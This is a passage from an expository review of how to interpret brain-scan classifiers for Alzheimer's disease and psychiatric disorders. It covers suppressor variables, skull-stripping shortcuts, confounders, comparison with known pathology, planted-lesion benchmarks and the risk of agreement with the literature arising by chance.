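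One remedy for linear models is to calculate the covariance between each input and the model's output, which shows where the recovered signal appears in the data. In the two-input example, the output is z, so the covariance is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. In a simulation, maps made this way correlated with the true signal map at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the raw weights. This method works only for linear models, although nonlinear ones have the same problem. It also can't separate two brain processes that rise and fall together.

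### Suppressors in artificial images

A suppressor can outrank an input that carries real signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested this with artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner could therefore help a classifier only by showing how much distractor to subtract from the upper left.

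They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, and scored explanation methods by how well they separated pixels with signal from pixels without it. Permuting one pixel at a time had a median AUC of only about 0.6, even with a signal strong enough for nearly perfect classification. The covariance method came close to 1.

In the example shown, permutation ranked the upper right corner, which had no signal, above the lower left, which had only signal. An investigator who keeps only the highest-ranked regions can therefore keep the suppressors and discard regions the disease affects. The classifiers were linear and the distractor was strong by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in brain scans.

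*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the covariance idea to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one input and then converts that model's weights. On a benchmark with known answers, PatternLocal assigned less false importance to suppressors than other methods did.

### A diseased region the model ignores

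The opposite error is to conclude that a region is healthy because silencing it does nothing. Suppose the disease shrinks region A, and the damage in A then causes damage in region B. Let A be z plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let B be A plus further noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model using only A is right 98% of the time, and a model using only B is right 81% of the time. B therefore carries a good deal of information about the disease, but it is a noisier copy of A and adds nothing once A is known. The best model gives B no weight, so silencing B has no effect.

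The frozen model never uses region B, so silencing region A lowers its accuracy to 50%, although a model trained on B would reach 81%. With redundancy, by contrast, a trained network can still use the second region when the first is silenced.

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, treat this case and the suppressor together. They ask whether each measurement varies with the experimental condition, and whether removing it would worsen the best possible prediction of the condition from all the measurements. They tried this on EEG recordings from 18 healthy men who were either resting or planning to reach for a target. Activity in the precuneus and anterior cingulate cortex varied with the instruction, but the results suggested that, as with region B, the instruction affected it only through other brain activity.

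For a clinical network, the same two questions give four combinations:

| Region differs between patients and healthy people | Silencing it harms the model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses a region that differs between the groups |
| Yes | No | The model ignores the region or can replace it |
| No | Yes | The region is a suppressor |
| No | No | Neither test gives evidence of a role |

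The third row needs a careful check of group differences, because comparing average volumes would miss a region that changes shape but not size. Weichwald and colleagues consider suppressors informative because they show that two brain measurements are connected.

A brain region may differ between the groups for reasons other than the disease. Experimenters can assign instructions at random, so Weichwald and colleagues could conclude that the instruction caused the changes in brain activity. But no one can assign Alzheimer's disease at random, so the difference may arise because the patients are older or because a different scanner produced their images.

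### Brain outlines and skull-stripping

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut is statistically linked to the diagnosis, but only because of how researchers chose the participants or processed the scans. One possible source is skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything but the brain from the scan, leaving a sharp artificial edge around it.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, examined the influence of skull-stripping using 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people. They prepared each scan with and without the skull. They also converted both versions to black and white by turning voxels above a brightness threshold white and the rest black, which removes the contrast between gray and white matter and leaves only shapes. A low threshold keeps most of the brain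 as one solid shape, while a high one also reveals the ventricles and hippocampi.

They trained the same network design separately on each version, up to 30 times with different splits and starting weights. The thresholds are percentages of the typical brightness of white matter:

| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy after skull-stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
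| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about 10 points on normal scans. Removing nearly all the internal detail after that lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, so the outline and size of the stripped brain are almost enough for the usual accuracy. Tinauer and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people.

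However, each accuracy comes from a network trained on that version of the scans, so this isn't silencing. The results show that outlines are enough for a network trained on them, but a network trained on normal scans might still use gray matter. A more direct test would run the network trained on normal stripped scans on test brains all cropped to the same outline.

Tinauer and colleagues have some evidence about that network from heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The heatmaps concentrated on the edge of the brain and resembled those from the low-threshold images (average correlation 0.58). An earlier study from the same group, *Interpretable Brain Disease Classification and Relevance-Guided Deep Learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2021), used a related method on scans from 128 patients and 290 healthy people. It found that features outside the brain were crucial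 to the classification. The researchers then added a training rule that steered relevance into brain tissue, and the new networks were more accurate than conventional ones.

Heatmaps may exaggerate the importance of edges, though. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. All five heatmap methods they tested, including layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark in test images regardless of which set the network was trained on. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. A bright rim around a skull-stripped brain is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on that edge. The gain in accuracy from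 the relevance rule is better evidence that the earlier networks were using unhelpful features.

It is debatable whether the brain's outline is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and aligning the scans doesn't fully remove the difference, so the outline reflects real atrophy. It is a coarse sign of disease rather than an artefact like a watermark.

The best evidence for an artefact comes from scans made in Graz, where the researchers work. The network for normal stripped scans scored 72.9% on these, down from 81.6% on the original scans, while the network for normal scans with the skull stayed about the same, at 72.3%, so skull-stripping lost nearly all its advantage. The networks for stripped black-and-white images at the two lower thresholds fell to 58.5% and 52.2%. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping had produced a systematic difference in brain volume between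 the original and Graz scans, which could explain these drops.

It can't explain all of them. At the middle threshold, the score of the network for scans with the skull also fell, from 72.7% to 51.9%. A fixed brightness threshold may produce different shapes on scans from another machine. The local patients and healthy volunteers also came from two separate studies, which could have introduced other differences.

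### Age, sex, scanner and head motion

Shortcuts commonly come from confounders, which are factors that influence the scan and are also linked to the diagnosis. Age is the most obvious one in dementia research. Suppose the patients in a dataset average 78 years old and the healthy people average 70, with a standard deviation of 7 years in each group. If the groups are the same size, calling everyone over 74 a patient and everyone else healthy would be right 72% of the time. A network can estimate age from the ventricles, so silencing them could lower its accuracy even if the disease had not affected them.

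Researchers can prevent this by choosing patients and healthy people of similar ages, as Tinauer and colleagues did with groups averaging 75.3 and 75.1 years old. Matching removes the link between age and diagnosis, but age can still act as a suppressor, meaning that it helps the network interpret other features. A hippocampus that is normal at 85 may be a sign of disease at 60, so a region that reveals only age can still improve the diagnosis. After matching, the effect of silencing that region may shrink without falling to zero.

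A network can use sex in both ways too. Men have larger heads on average, so a network can use head size as a clue if the patient group contains more men. In Tinauer and colleagues' matched groups, men made up 57% of the patients and 51% of the healthy people, a difference too small to help the network much. If the sexes are balanced, the network may still use sex to adjust what counts as a normal volume.

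Scanners differ in contrast, noise and distortion, and a model can use these differences to predict the diagnosis when some hospitals contribute mostly patients. Tinauer and colleagues selected their scans from a pool of 3,269. One site had supplied 83 scans of patients and 24 of healthy people, another 11 and 122, and a third 80 scans of healthy people and none of patients. The imbalance between manufacturers was smaller, with patients accounting for 38% of the scans from GE machines and 28% of those from Siemens machines. The researchers matched the groups on age and sex but not on site, so a network that could recognise the site might still have classified scans more accurately by using it.

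Head motion is harder to control because researchers often don't measure it during structural scans. People with dementia may have trouble lying still. Movement blurs the image and can make the cortex look thinner, which is easy to mistake for atrophy. In functional MRI, it also changes the measured correlations between regions. Excluding the worst scans helps, but patients may still have moved slightly more than healthy people in the remaining scans.

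### Finding shortcuts with and without silencing

Silencing can expose a shortcut confined to a known place or channel. An investigator can silence printed text in the corner of an image, the skull, or an electrode that picks up jaw movement, and see whether performance falls. Clark and colleagues did this in the watermark experiment by testing both networks on images with no watermarks. The AUC of the network trained on unevenly distributed watermarks fell from 0.92 to 0.86, while that of the network trained on evenly distributed watermarks stayed at 0.89. Removing the watermarks distinguished the two networks, which the heatmaps had not done.

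A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the silenced part is a shortcut. If silencing the skull makes diagnosis less accurate, the network may have been using head size to adjust the hippocampal volume, which is legitimate. The investigator should therefore also check whether the feature differs between patients and healthy people. If it doesn't, it is more likely to be a suppressor, a feature that helps the model by correcting for irrelevant variation in another feature. For the area outside the brain, the investigator can also train a new network on the background alone. If its accuracy is above chance, the background contains information about the diagnosis.

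Silencing regions one at a time works badly for a shortcut that extends through the whole image, such as scanner noise, contrast, motion blur or signs of age. The map may be nearly blank, as with a signal spread over the cortex, or it may highlight the tissue where the shortcut is clearest, which an investigator could mistake for a disease region. If the shortcut lies in fine texture, filtering that texture out of the whole scan might reveal it, much as removing a frequency band from every EEG channel did in Ellis and colleagues' depression networks. Age and motion affect too many features for this filtering to work well.

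Matched groups are a better test for a confounder that researchers have recorded. If accuracy falls sharply when the test set contains patients and healthy people of the same age, sex and site, the network was probably using one of these factors. Matching makes the dataset smaller, and it can't correct for a factor nobody measured.

Data from new sites can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but only if the clue and the diagnosis aren't linked in the new data. Clark and colleagues' network did worst, with an AUC of 0.79, on images in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, because the watermark then pushed it toward wrong answers, while removing the watermark only took away a clue. If a new hospital's patients are also older than its healthy volunteers, a network that relies on age will do well there too. A drop in performance at a new site also doesn't identify the cause,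 as the scans from Graz show.

Investigators can test one suspected cause at a time by editing scans. They can add simulated motion to the scans of healthy people, or change the contrast to imitate another scanner, and see whether the predicted probability of disease rises. A generative model can make similar edits to anatomical features such as head size. The most realistic test for scanner effects is to scan the same volunteers on two machines within a few days. Any consistent difference in the network's predictions must then come from the scanning.

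## Comparing the results with known disease biology

A network can pass every available test for shortcuts and still depend on regions that are not involved in the disease. Researchers therefore compare the map of regions it depends on with what is already known about the disease. A wrong map can pass some of these comparisons much more easily than others.

The weakest check is to take the highest-ranked regions and cite papers that mention them. According to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, researchers mostly judge heatmaps by eye. For example, relevance in the hippocampus seems reasonable because Alzheimer's disease strongly affects it. Matching a staging scheme, which sets out the order in which a disease reaches different regions, is harder. Measuring the overlap with a meta-analysis of patient scans is stricter again, because the researcher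 can't choose which findings to count. Comparing the map with tissue examined after death is better still, since the tissue shows the disease process itself. Planting lesions in the images is the strongest test of a mapping method because only then does the researcher know the right map for certain, although this test reveals nothing about a real disease.

### Predicting who will develop dementia

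In *Identifying the regional substrates predictive of Alzheimer's disease progression*, Kwak, Stanford and Dayan (2022) looked for the brain regions that predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia. They trained a network on gray matter maps from 110 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 109 healthy people. Spinal fluid tests had shown abnormal amyloid and tau in all the patients and in none of the healthy people. They tested the network on 115 people with mild cognitive impairment and abnormal amyloid, of whom 34 progressed to dementia within 18 months and 81 stayed stable.

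The network separated patients from healthy people with an accuracy of up to 93.75%. Among 115 people with mild cognitive impairment, it correctly classified 85 (73.9%) as progressing or stable, with an AUC of 0.74. It recognised 62% of those who progressed and 78% of those who stayed stable. Answering "stable" every time would have been right for 81 people, four fewer than the network, so the AUC is better evidence that the network had learned something useful. The published 95% interval for accuracy, 69.6% to 77.2%, looks too narrow, since an ordinary interval for 85 out of 115 runs from about 65% to 81%.

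To find the important regions, Kwak and colleagues set the gray matter values to zero in one region at a time. They expressed the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy (the relative loss), much as Ellis and colleagues did for EEG channels.

The hippocampus, fusiform gyrus, inferior temporal gyrus and precuneus had the largest effects on accuracy, on both sides of the brain. The paper plots the ten largest effects as bars without exact figures, on an axis marked from 10% to 25%. A relative loss of 10% would lower accuracy from 73.9% to 66.5%, and a 25% loss would lower it to 55.4%. Region size was almost unrelated to the effect (R² = 0.01), so the usual bias towards large regions doesn't explain the ranking. When the researchers moved a cube 5 voxels wide through the medial temporal lobe, the hippocampus and amygdala mattered most.

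Losses of this size are suspicious, though. Always answering "stable" would be 70.4% accurate, so any relative loss above 5% makes the network less accurate than that. Because zeroed gray matter resembles atrophy, the silenced network may have started to classify stable people as progressing. If it classified all 115 people as progressing, accuracy would be 29.6%, a relative loss of 60%. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect how strongly zeroing each region biases the network towards a diagnosis, rather than how much the network normally relies on atrophy there. Reporting the results separately for the 34 people who progressed and the 81 who stayed stable would show whether this happened.

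The training data also included no one with mild cognitive impairment. The network learned to distinguish people with established dementia from healthy people, so it could have missed a region whose shrinkage is informative only at an earlier stage.

### The claimed agreement with Braak stages

Kwak and colleagues say their results agree with established staging models. Heiko and Eva Braak published the best known of these in 1991. It tracks tangles of tau protein through the brain. The tangles appear first in and around the entorhinal cortex (stages I and II), then in limbic areas such as the hippocampus and amygdala (III and IV), and finally across the rest of the outer cortex (V and VI).

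The researchers silenced all the regions of each stage together. Silencing stage III had the largest effect, stages I/II and IV also had large effects, and stages V and VI had smaller ones. The result for the late stages is the most convincing because they cover most of the outer cortex, so silencing them did less damage despite removing much more tissue.

The peak at stage III is harder to interpret, because the order in which tangles spread doesn't predict which stage will best separate people who progress to dementia from those who don't. If tangles start in stages I and II, those regions might be expected to matter most. Stage III regions may separate the groups better because people with mild cognitive impairment already have damage in the earlier regions, whether or not they are about to progress. But the same argument could have explained a peak at stage IV or V, because people close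 to dementia should be further along. The researchers would need to commit to a prediction before running the test.

The ranking of single regions is less consistent with the known spread of tangles than the paper's summary suggests. The precuneus was one of the top four regions, but tangles reach that part of the outer cortex late. The abstract and conclusion omit it when they claim agreement with earlier work. The entorhinal cortex, where tangles first appear in the scheme, does not have its own bar in the chart of the top ten regions.

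### Overlap with 77 earlier studies

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, measured how well their results agreed with earlier findings instead of choosing papers to cite. They trained networks on scans from 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy people, and the best design was 87.2% accurate. They compared the results with a meta-analysis of 77 studies covering 3,817 other people. Each study had compared gray matter voxel by voxel between patients and healthy people, and together the studies reported 773 locations where the groups differed. The meta-analysis kept only the places where these locations clustered more than expected by chance.

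The overlap measure was the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both maps) / (voxels in map A + voxels in map B)

It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. Wang and colleagues tested three heatmap methods, none of which silences regions, and the weights of a simpler linear classifier. They also ran the methods on artificial data in which they had brightened the hippocampus in half the images. These were the best scores:

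| Method | Brightened hippocampus, one person's scan | Brightened hippocampus, 250 people's scans | Alzheimer's disease, against the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Linear classifier's weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

No method scored above 0.80 on the artificial data, even though they contained a single, known signal in one structure, so the 0.55 for a real disease in the last column is fairly good. It is also far above chance, since two unrelated maps that each cover 5% of the brain would have an expected score of about 0.05.

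However, each score comes from the best match among 850 versions of a heatmap. A heatmap has a value at every voxel, so the researchers had to choose how much to smooth it and what cut-off to use before comparing it with the meta-analysis. They tried 17 levels of smoothing (including none) and 50 cut-offs. Choosing the settings on half of the 77 studies and scoring the result on the other half would give a fairer figure. The researchers had also removed white matter and the ventricles from the scans, so the network could depend on fewer areas outside the meta-analysis map.

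A useful baseline would be a map made without the network, such as an outline of both hippocampi and the tissue around them. If that map also scored about 0.5, the heatmaps would have added little to what a neurologist could have drawn.

A perfect score for agreement with the meta-analysis map isn't the right goal, because a faithful map of a network that uses only the hippocampus would miss most of the regions in the meta-analysis.

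### Diagnoses confirmed after death

Doctors can misdiagnose the type of dementia during life, and many patients have several diseases at once. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (2026) avoids relying on clinical diagnoses by studying people whose brains pathologists examined after death. The researchers had MRI scans from 950 such people and trained networks to predict six findings: amyloid, tau, amyloid in the walls of blood vessels (cerebral amyloid angiopathy), the protein TDP-43, Lewy bodies, and hippocampal sclerosis (severe cell loss in the hippocampus).

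They made the maps from a network that received only the scan. One method was occlusion in 100 test subjects, and five others used gradients, relevance or Shapley values. They then compared the maps with an ordinary voxel-by-voxel analysis of gray matter in 512 people from the same dataset. The table sets the network's balanced accuracy beside the result of that analysis:

| Finding after death | Balanced accuracy from the scan | Gray matter difference between people with and without it |
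|---|---|---|
| TDP-43 | 0.79 | None found |
| Amyloid | 0.72 | Found |
| Tau | 0.64 | Found |
| Hippocampal sclerosis | 0.56 | Not reported |
| Lewy bodies | 0.54 | None found |
| Cerebral amyloid angiopathy | 0.53 | Found |

The researchers report partial overlap between the two kinds of map for amyloid, tau and cerebral amyloid angiopathy, and regard it as support for the maps' biological plausibility. The overlap can't provide that support for amyloid angiopathy, because the network had hardly learned to detect the condition. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, and guessing gives 0.50, though its map may cover plausible tissue. The maps for hippocampal sclerosis highlighted the hippocampus, but this is not very reassuring because accuracy for that condition was only 0.56.

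The network predicted TDP-43 best of all, although the ordinary analysis found no difference in gray matter. The network may have picked up a pattern that comparisons of single voxels miss. But the ordinary analysis had TDP-43 results for only 241 people, 76 of them positive, so it could easily have overlooked a real difference.

Autopsy gives these networks better labels, but each label applies to the whole person and doesn't show where in the brain the protein was. To check the map directly, pathologists would have to measure tau in many regions of each brain, and the researchers would then correlate those amounts with each region's silencing effect. The disease could also have spread between scan and death, which were up to 15 years apart. The researchers reasonably call their comparison qualitative and their maps exploratory.

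### Planted lesions

With artificial lesions, the correct answer is known. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed two small round lesions in half of their images. The background was either computer-generated noise or a real slice of a brain scan. Their networks detected the lesions with about 98% accuracy on noise and 94% on brain slices.

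The heatmaps were much less reliable than the networks. They varied strongly between the eight methods and between backgrounds, even though the lesions were the same. Several methods mostly reproduced the background. Three methods marked lesions in images that had none, mainly on the brain slices. In a clinic, a doctor could mistake such a mark for a finding.

The choice of score matters here because lesions are small. Two circles 10 pixels across cover about 157 of an image's 26,880 pixels. A heatmap that marked all of those and 1% of the remaining pixels would have an excellent AUC, but 267 of its 424 marked pixels would be wrong. Budding and colleagues therefore put more trust in measures of precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to a lesion.

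Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, made the task more realistic by adding lesions to brain slices from about 1,000 healthy young adults. Each slice had three to five lesions, designed to resemble the white matter spots common in older people. All the lesions in a slice were either round or irregular, and the network had to tell which. The researchers compared the heatmaps with those from an untrained network and with simple edge detectors, a good way to expose methods that only trace outlines. Heatmap methods again differed greatly on the same trained network. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, and Gjølbye and colleagues have since reused the images.

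The heatmaps usually missed some of the lesions. Oliveira and colleagues score this as an error, but the heatmaps may correctly show which lesions the network used. All the lesions in a slice have the same type of shape, so one clear example is enough for the diagnosis, and silencing one lesion at a time might have no effect. Even with planted lesions, the researcher knows only where the information is, not how much of it the network used.

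Siegel and colleagues object that planted lesions turn the task into spotting something artificial. They instead left the scans unaltered and gave the network a target that depends on a single brain structure. For the hippocampus, the target was the part of its volume that other brain measurements couldn't account for. When they trained a new network on scans without the hippocampus, the share of variation in the target that it explained fell from 0.72 to 0.04. The method worked less well for the brain stem, where the share fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

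None of these three studies tested occlusion, though all three designs would suit it. In a network trained on Siegel and colleagues' corrected hippocampal volume, silencing the hippocampus should greatly increase the error, while silencing any other region should have little effect. A large effect from another region would suggest that the silencing method is faulty or that the network uses that region only to cancel noise.

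### How much agreement luck can produce

Suppose an atlas has 90 regions, the literature links 12 of them to a disease, and a model's ten highest-ranked regions include some of the 12. If the model had picked its ten at random, the expected number of matches would be

10 × 12/90 = 1.3

At least one match would happen by luck 78% of the time, so a paper that highlights one familiar region has shown almost nothing. Four or more matches would happen by luck only 2.5% of the time.

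That 2.5% assumes that the ten choices are independent, but brain regions come in left and right pairs that tend to rank together. If five pairs are chosen at random from 45, and six of the 45 are known, the chance of four or more matching regions rises to 12.5%. The leading regions in Kwak and colleagues' result formed four such pairs. They had also flipped some training scans from left to right, which makes a network more likely to treat both sides alike, so finding a region on both sides does not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

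A bias towards large regions can further raise the expected number of matches. If the 12 known regions are large and the model is twice as likely to pick each of them as any other, it is about 2.3. Networks trained on shuffled diagnoses are a better baseline than random picking, because their maps have the same biases towards size and symmetry and so show how many matches those biases produce.

Selective citation makes a chance match even more likely, because researchers can add to the list of known regions after seeing the map. The 77 studies in Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis reported 773 locations, an average of more than eight for each of 90 regions. The locations weren't spread evenly, but an author could still find support for a great many regions. Researchers can prevent this by writing down the list before making the map.

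Real agreement between a network's map and the studies used to check it can also come from an error that affects both, such as distortion from head motion. Shared errors are more likely for the multi-pathology model because the model and its gray matter analysis used scans from the same people.

MRI shows tissue loss, not the proteins that cause it. The Braak scheme describes tau tangles, whereas Kwak and colleagues' network received maps of gray matter. Tau-related damage often shrinks tissue, but so do other processes. TDP-43, Lewy bodies and amyloid in blood vessels are each present in 30% to 80% of Alzheimer's cases, and a network that depends on the hippocampus could be responding to damage from any mixture of these. Kwak and colleagues chose patients by spinal fluid tests, which confirm amyloid and tau but don't rule out the rest.

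### What a mismatch can mean

Rahman and colleagues give interpretability two goals: to check models and to extract new insights about the field. These goals conflict, because if we believe a map only when it matches known anatomy, we can't learn anything new from it.

Some of the multi-pathology maps highlight the brain stem, which isn't a characteristic site of early Alzheimer's disease. Many are also much stronger on one side of the brain, although none of the six conditions usually affects one side more than the other.

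An artefact could plausibly explain the brain stem result. The brain stem has high-contrast edges, and Siegel and colleagues found that relevance propagation tends to highlight such edges whatever the task. The multi-pathology researchers suggest imperfect alignment, scanner effects or features that merely accompany the disease as possible causes. An artefact of silencing should weaken or move when the investigator changes the replacement value. An artefact of the scans should also appear in networks trained to predict something unrelated to dementia.

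The researchers point out that the one-sided maps may reflect differences between the two sides of the brain, because occluding a region leaves the matching region on the other side in place. Such differences grow with age, and more so with dementia. Flipping the test scans from left to right would help show whether the effect comes from the brains, in which case it would move with the tissue, or from the network, in which case it would stay on the same side of the image.

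Redundancy is a better explanation when an expected region is missing, since another region may supply the same information. It can also make an unexpected region appear on the map, as when a network uses large ventricles as a sign of a small hippocampus. Silencing the suspected redundant regions together would test this. Kwak and colleagues found that most regions had little effect in their network, and they speculate that this reflects spare capacity in the brain that protects people from decline. But silencing a region can have little effect on a network even if the person needs that region badly. They would have to show that people with more spare tissue decline more slowly.

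If the effect is concentrated in some of the patients, a disease subtype is a likely explanation. Page and colleagues describe subtypes of Alzheimer's disease that include patients whose worst atrophy is outside the medial temporal lobe. If such patients account for most of the precuneus effect, the result is real but doesn't apply to everyone. Their scans should show measurable shrinkage in the precuneus.

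Most regions that a model newly links to a disease will probably be false discoveries. Some may be real, because a network can combine many small changes, while traditional studies test one voxel at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of the 78 regions not yet linked to a disease really are affected, and that the model flags 80% of the affected regions and, by mistake, 10% of the others. That gives about three real discoveries and seven false ones. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, about 78% of the regions that pass both will be real.

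Retraining the network on the same scans isn't an independent test, because the new network can repeat the old mistakes. Stronger evidence would come from measuring the brain region directly in new patients, following it as they get worse, and examining the tissue after death.

### Disorders with no agreed anatomy

Schizophrenia and depression have no accepted map of affected brain regions to compare the results with. Doctors diagnose both from symptoms, and no examination of tissue can confirm the diagnosis. Patients differ from healthy people on average, but the differences are mostly small and spread over many regions. If a region's average volume differs between the two groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best cut-off on that volume would classify only 54% of people correctly.

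Citing earlier papers is even less useful here. If past studies have together reported 60 of 90 regions, ten regions picked at random will on average include nearly seven with support in the literature. Jelitzki and colleagues' two schizophrenia networks overlapped mainly in the right frontal lobe, and a reader could find papers that agree, but could probably also have found papers to support an overlap in the left temporal lobe.

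Other evidence doesn't require agreement on which brain regions the illness affects. If a region matters to the illness, its measurements should vary with symptom severity among patients, and silencing it should have a similar effect on scans from hospitals that weren't part of the training. Researchers should also study patients who have never taken medication, since long-term treatment may itself change the brain.

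Schizophrenia researchers can also test the method on their own scans. Siegel and colleagues created "artificial diseases" by labelling people as ill if they had a high value for one brain structure and a low value for another. Researchers could label their scans in this way, train the same kind of network and check whether silencing reveals the two structures. The test might well fail with a sample as small as the 192 people in Jelitzki and colleagues' study. If it did, there would be little reason to trust the map for schizophrenia, where the signal is probably weaker and nobody knows where it should be.
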